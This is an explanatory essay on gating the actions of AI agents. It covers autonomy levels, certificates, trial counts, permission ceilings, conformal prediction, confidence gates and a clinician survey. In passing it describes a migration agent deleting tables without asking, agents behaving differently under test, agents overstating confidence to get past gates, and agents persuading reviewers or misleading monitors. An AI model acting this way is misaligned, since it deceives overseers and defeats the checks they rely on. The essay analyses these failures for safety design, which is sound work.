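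A test can be long and thorough, but it can't cover the details of a job that doesn't exist yet. Those details are available at a gate, which has to work quickly because it may run thousands of times a day.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without its user. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role.

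| Level | User's role | How the migration would go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The owner plans and runs the migration, and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The owner and the agent share the planning and the work, and the owner can take over any step |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but regularly asks for the owner's advice |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the owner only when it is stuck or wants to take a consequential action |
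| 5 | Observer | The owner can read the log and switch the agent off, but has no other control |

A developer can set an agent's level of autonomy independently of its abilities. A very capable agent can work at level 2, and a weaker one can work alone on a simple, well-defined task.

Higher levels of autonomy depend more on the agent's self-knowledge. The owner decides when to involve the agent at level 1, but by level 4 the agent has to recognise when it is stuck or when an action is consequential, and then involve the owner. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem. At level 4, the migration agent might well have deleted the tables without asking, because it thought it could undo the deletion.

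They also propose autonomy certificates. An outside body, such as AISI or METR, would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at that level and no higher. The body would then run its own private tests. If the tools or the environment changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, though minor changes could go through a faster review.

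To find an agent's level, evaluators would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it missed a target success rate, they would repeat the tasks with a user who only approves or rejects actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on. They would base the level on the least user involvement the agent needed to reach the target.

This procedure measures how much help an agent needs, not whether it knows when to ask. With a target of 95%, an agent that completes 95% of its tasks alone would reach level 5 even if it foresaw none of its failures. To test self-knowledge, evaluators could plant problems that the agent can't solve, such as backups that its account can't restore, and count how often it stops or asks for help.

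*Soei* (2026) proposes levels of autonomy for coding agents based on the quality of their reports. Before an agent may hand back work without step-by-step approval, every claim in its report must be verified or openly flagged as unverified. Before it may deploy software alone, it needs a record that others can replay, and there must be a way to revoke its permission if its results get worse. These conditions address overclaiming, but an agent that reports finished work honestly can still fail to foresee that a database will be lost.

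### How many trials a test needs

Suppose the owner wants to be 95% confident that the agent misses fewer than 1% of the planted problems. An agent that misses exactly 1% gets through n independent trials without a failure with probability 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% when

n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

so the agent has to pass 299 trials in a row. If the owner allows one failure, the test needs 473 trials. To show a failure rate below 0.1% with no failures, it needs 2,995.

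Good agents will often fail such a test. An agent that misses only 0.5% of the problems completes 299 trials without a miss just 22% of the time.

Running 299 weekend-long migrations, at one per weekend, would take almost six years. An evaluator could save time by restarting a job from just before the dangerous step, as Anthropic did when it investigated its hacking incidents. But 299 replays of one migration would provide very little evidence about how the agent handles others.

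Running more trials also works poorly when an agent behaves differently under test. Suppose an agent misses 5% of the problems in real jobs but none when it recognises a test, which it does 95% of the time. Its failure rate in the test is then 0.25%, and it has a 47% chance of passing all 299 trials. This is a practical concern because newer Claude models often remark that they might be in a test. Evidence from real jobs avoids the problem, but it is available only after the agent has started work.

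### Authority that rises and falls with the evidence

An agent may change after its owner has tested it, for example by storing new memories, gaining a tool or starting to use subagents. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, ask when a permission granted before such a change should still apply.

In their scheme, the user's original grant fixes a ceiling B, which is a set of effects that the agent may have on the outside world. At any later time, software proposes an active set of permissions P, and the agent receives

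P ∩ B,

meaning only the permissions that are in both sets. The software can reduce the agent's authority freely, but it can raise it only on evidence that the grant specified in advance. However well the agent performs, the ceiling stays where it is until the user issues a new grant.

The grant also lists the kinds of change under which it stays in force. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent asks for nothing new. A new phase of the task can count as a change. An agent that moves from testing code to deploying it can do much more damage, even with the same model and tools. In the migration, the equivalent change is the move from copying the records to deleting the originals.

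An agent's own track record is weak evidence for giving it more authority, because its test results and error rates often come from the same session that would receive that authority. Zhang and Zhang would let such evidence affect how much of the authority under the ceiling is active. But if the agent can produce the evidence itself, the ceiling is the only guaranteed limit. Guaranteeing a lower limit requires evidence the agent can't produce, such as a result from an independent evaluator or a new signature from a person.

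The paper proves that an agent can't exceed the ceiling if every protected action passes through a monitor that the agent can't alter, and if the monitor knows everything an action might do. The second condition is hard to meet, because a tool may do more than its name suggests.

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) adds a distinction between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies. Suppose a trading agent did well in tests under calm market conditions. After a crash, the test results are still valid, but they no longer apply to the market the agent is working in. The authorization system could then lower the agent's trading limits or require human approval, even though the agent itself has not changed.

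The system also rejects outdated approvals. Each change in the agent's authority gets a new version number. If an order is approved under version 41 but is still queued when version 42 tightens the limits, the system blocks it. Shajari tested the design only in scripted scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software follows its rules, but they can't show whether the rules would prevent much harm.

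### How a robot decides to ask for help

One method for gating individual actions comes from robotics and offers a statistical guarantee. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system called KnowNo for robots that use a language model to plan. Suppose a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. KnowNo uses a technique called conformal prediction to decide whether the robot should act or ask:

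1. The language model proposes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The software records the probability f that the model gives to each.
3. Before deployment, the researchers do this for N example scenarios and label the correct option in each. The score of an example is 1 − f(correct option), so it is high when the model gave the correct option a low probability.
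4. They sort the scores from low to high and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the failure rate that the user will accept. Call this score q.
5. In a new scenario, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
6. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

With 400 examples and an accepted failure rate of 15%, q is the 341st score. Suppose q is 0.8. The software then keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.6 and the metal one 0.3, the software keeps both and the robot asks for help.

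The guarantee holds because a new scenario's score is equally likely to take any of the 401 positions among the old scores and itself, as long as the new scenario comes from the same distribution. It lands in one of the first 341 positions with a probability of about 85%, and the correct option is then among those that the software keeps. (In practice, Ren and colleagues used a slightly stricter cut-off to allow for an unlucky set of examples.)

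KnowNo works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. GPT-3.5 was strongly biased towards the options labelled D and E, and KnowNo still reached its target success rate in a kitchen task. But it asked for help in 86% of scenarios, compared with 67% when it used Google's PaLM 2. With this method, an agent that knows its limits poorly takes up more of people's time, but it doesn't fail more often than the user agreed to accept.

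For jobs with several steps, KnowNo scores a whole sequence by the lowest probability the model gave to a correct option at any step. In a test with a target of 75%, a robot arm sorted toy food correctly in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. It needed help at 58% of the steps and in 92% of the trials.

The guarantee also assumes that people give correct answers, that the text the model reads describes everything relevant, and that the robot can carry out the chosen action. In the kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, above its target of 85%, but it completed only 76% of the tasks, presumably because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

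The greatest weakness for safety is that the guarantee covers an average. A success rate of 85% could mean 90% on routine jobs and 40% on the unusual tenth, which may include the most dangerous jobs. The guarantee also lapses if the agent moves to a new kind of task. And the method can't catch a mistake that the model is very confident about. If the migration agent gives "delete the old tables" a probability of 99%, that option will usually be the only one left, and the agent will go ahead with it.

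*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) applies conformal prediction to language models that judge which of several responses a person would prefer. The method first produces a shortlist that very probably contains the right response. A separate statistical test then determines whether the system may pick one automatically. If not, the system abstains or passes the decision on. The paper covers choices between finished responses, which are easier to repeat and score than a long job.

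Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, discuss agents that help investigate faults in drug manufacturing. They note that researchers have used conformal prediction to forecast how business processes will unfold, but have not yet connected it to controlling agents during live work. In their proposal, an activity's regulatory risk sets the default amount of oversight, and high uncertainty brings in a person regardless of that default.

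### What a gate lets through

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are harmful. A gate flags 70% of the harmful actions and 20% of the others.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a person | 35 | 190 | 225 |
| Passed automatically | 15 | 760 | 775 |

Of the 775 actions that pass automatically, 15 (1.9%) are harmful, compared with 5% without a gate. A gate that held back 225 actions at random would let through about 39 harmful ones. Even so, if harmful actions occur independently, a 40-step job has a 45% chance of including at least one that the gate misses. The example is also generous, because the gate, treated as a yes-or-no forecast, has an AUROC of 0.75, well above what GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 reached on SWE-bench Pro.

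These figures assume that the reviewers stop all 35 harmful actions they see. But only about one in six flagged actions is harmful, so reviewers mostly approve harmless ones. If they refused 13.6% of the harmful actions they saw, as the testers in Anthropic's approval experiment did, they would stop about 5, and about 45 of the 50 would go ahead. Feng and colleagues add that a misaligned agent could exploit inattentive users by gradually persuading them to approve riskier actions.

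Ji and colleagues argue that a confidence signal helps only if people can understand it, the workflow lets someone act on it, and someone is accountable for the result. They cite interfaces that make people think before accepting an AI's advice, which can reduce overreliance but may take more effort to use. That extra effort is a serious drawback when there are 225 reviews to get through.

A new kind of task can weaken a gate without any visible sign. Suppose the agent starts working with an unfamiliar database, 100 of its 1,000 actions are now harmful, and the gate catches only 40% of them. It still flags 20% of the harmless actions. People now review 40 + 180 = 220 actions, almost the same number as before, but 60 harmful actions pass instead of 15. An owner who tracks only the number of reviews would miss the change. Checking a random sample of the passed actions would help, because a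 sample of 50 would contain about four harmful actions on average instead of one.

### Why a gate can reward overstatement

An agent may also learn to overstate its confidence in order to get past a gate. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, analyse an agent whose training rewards both accurate confidence and approval. Let p be the true chance that an action succeeds, r the chance that the agent reports, and q(r) the probability that the gate approves the action. The agent's payoff is

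−w_C(r − p)² + w_A × q(r) × R,

where R is the reward for the task, and w_C and w_A are the weights on calibration and autonomy. The first term is the Brier penalty. The second is zero when the gate blocks the action, since a blocked agent earns no reward for the task.

In the simplest case, the probability of approval equals the report, w_C is 1, and approval is worth 0.2. The payoff is then −(r − p)² + 0.2r. Its slope, −2(r − p) + 0.2, is zero when

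r = p + 0.1.

An agent with a 60% chance of success does best by reporting 70%. An owner who knew the weights could correct for this by subtracting 10 percentage points from every report. But reports can't exceed 100%, so the agent reports 100% whether its chance of success is 90% or 99%, and the owner can't tell which from the report.

Most gates use a cut-off instead. An agent whose true chance is below the cut-off r₀ gains by reporting exactly r₀ whenever

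w_A × R > w_C(r₀ − p)².

With the same weights and a cut-off of 0.9, the agent reports 0.9 for every action with a true chance between about 0.45 and 0.9.

In the trilemma, an agent is helpful if it always chooses the action with the highest task reward, calibrated if it reports the true chance of success for every action, and fully autonomous if the gate always approves. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can have all three properties if the best action sometimes has a chance of success below the gate's threshold. In those cases, an agent that is helpful and calibrated must choose that action and report a chance of success too low for the gate to approve reliably.

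If an agent may act without permission only when its reported confidence is above a simple cut-off, it can have any two of honest reporting, full autonomy and the use of difficult but more useful actions, but not all three. It can report honestly and accept that it will need permission for some actions. It can overstate its confidence and do everything alone. Or it can report honestly and replace difficult actions with safer, less useful ones.

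The theorem itself is almost a matter of definition, because a gate that approved everything would be pointless. The incentive to overstate is the more serious problem, and raising the cut-off only partly solves it. If the owner wants to approve actions with a true chance of at least p_min, the right cut-off is

r₀ = p_min + √(w_A × R / w_C).

The agent still overstates, but it gains by doing so only when its true chance is at least p_min, so the gate makes the right decisions. But because r₀ can't exceed 1, for this to work approval can be worth at most a hundredth of the weight on calibration if p_min is 90%, and at most a ten-thousandth if p_min is 99%. Gates that guard against the worst losses need the highest p_min, so they are the easiest to corrupt.

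The model assumes that the agent knows its true chance of success, which real agents often don't. Training can still favour high reports even if the agent doesn't know they are too high. The model also requires calibration on every action. An agent that reports its average success rate each time would pass an owner's ordinary calibration check, and it would get every action approved if that average were above the cut-off.

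Overstatement is slow to detect. According to a bound in the paper, about 600 tasks with known results are enough to detect an overstatement of 10 percentage points with error rates of at most 5%. For an overstatement of one percentage point, the bound is about 60,000 tasks.

In their experiment, Lovén and colleagues had the small model Qwen2.5-7B answer 100 questions many times without training it, and software picked the answer with the highest payoff out of 32. The payoff combined a Brier penalty with a bonus if the model's confidence reached a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.7, 66% of the selected answers to hard questions had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% of answers without selection. When the researchers removed the bonus, the same selection halved the Brier score. Two other small models gave similar results. This shows that selecting for approval favours overstated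 confidence, as the formula predicts, but not that ordinary training of large agents would have the same effect.

The paper offers two solutions, and both give up full autonomy. One is a binding rule that makes the agent hand over any action with too low a chance of success. Someone has to enforce the rule, and the reviewers who take over have to be competent, because careless ones would undo much of the benefit. The other is to have a separate model make the forecasts and reward it only for accuracy. This model needs as much information about the agent's chances as the agent has. The external calibrators that researchers train on past runs partly meet these conditions, because they aren't rewarded for getting actions approved, but they often can't predict which runs will fail.

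### Gates based on consequences

A gate can also depend on how much damage an action could do. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares the expected loss from a mistake with the time a person would spend on a review. If a review takes half an hour and a mistake would lose 1,000 hours, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.5/1,000, or 0.05%. Few agents can tell a 0.05% chance from a 1% chance, so it makes sense to ask every time before such actions.

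Suppose that 100 of the agent's 1,000 actions are irreversible, including 20 of the 50 harmful ones. A harmful action costs 1,000 hours if it is irreversible and one hour otherwise. Suppose also that human reviewers stop every harmful action they see. The table compares the earlier confidence gate with a rule that sends every irreversible action, and nothing else, to a human reviewer.

| | Confidence gate | Review of irreversible actions |
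|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 225 | 100 |
| Irreversible harmful actions that pass | 6 | 0 |
| Reversible harmful actions that pass | 9 | 30 |
| Total loss | 6,009 hours | 30 hours |

The second gate lets through twice as many harmful actions as the first, but it loses far less time and requires fewer than half as many reviews. Adding the confidence gate for reversible actions would save another 21 hours but require 195 more reviews, which is worthwhile only if each review takes less than about six and a half minutes.

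These numbers are invented, and they favour the second gate by assuming that it always identifies irreversible actions correctly. A gate that relied on the migration agent's own assessment of reversibility would have let the deletion through, so the gate has to work out reversibility from the command and its target. It also shouldn't rely on the agent's reasoning, which misled one of Anthropic's monitors during the hacking exercises. Some actions will still be hard to classify, such as a small change to a settings file that might stop all future backups.

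A reviewer who reads "delete old tables, backup available" may also approve the deletion. Requiring a trial restore first is a safeguard that doesn't depend on the reviewer being alert.

An agent's confidence is still useful alongside such rules. In the scheme Rombach and colleagues propose, low confidence can trigger human review of an action that would normally need no approval. An owner could add a rule that high confidence never cancels a required approval. The agent would then gain nothing by overstating its confidence about the most dangerous actions.

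### What clinicians want from a gate

Medicine may soon have to settle these questions. A bill in the US Congress would let AI systems qualify to prescribe drugs, and Utah is running a pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 136 US clinicians who prescribe drugs. The survey described a mechanism that stops the agent and sends the case to a clinician when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold. Of those who answered, 67.4% said they would not permit AI agents to prescribe without this mechanism.

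The clinicians also cared about calibration. They rated agents against one that never escalates, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better for patient safety. An agent with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71, and one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06, so they seem to think a gate with unreliable confidence is worse than no gate. They may be right if clinicians watch the agent less closely because they expect it to ask, but the survey didn't test this. The question also left out discrimination, which a gate needs too.

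The clinicians wanted different information after an escalation depending on why the agent was unsure. When the evidence supported several treatments, 71.0% wanted a summary of the competing options, and 15.3% wanted no recommendation. When the agent had seen too few similar cases, 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% wanted no recommendation. To meet these preferences, an agent would need to recognise which kind of uncertainty it had, which is a harder test of self-knowledge than giving a single confidence figure.

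Regulators, independent clinical boards and similar bodies together received 59.5% of the answers about who should set the threshold, though no single body received a majority. AI companies received 5.3%. These results fit the argument that whoever gains from approval shouldn't decide whether to grant it.

Most respondents worked in one university hospital system, and their answers are opinions, not evidence that escalation protects patients. They wanted a gate, but most didn't support autonomous prescribing. At most about 5% supported new prescriptions without a clinician's sign-off, even for low-risk drugs. Support was highest, at 23.5%, for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, where a mistake would probably do the least harm.
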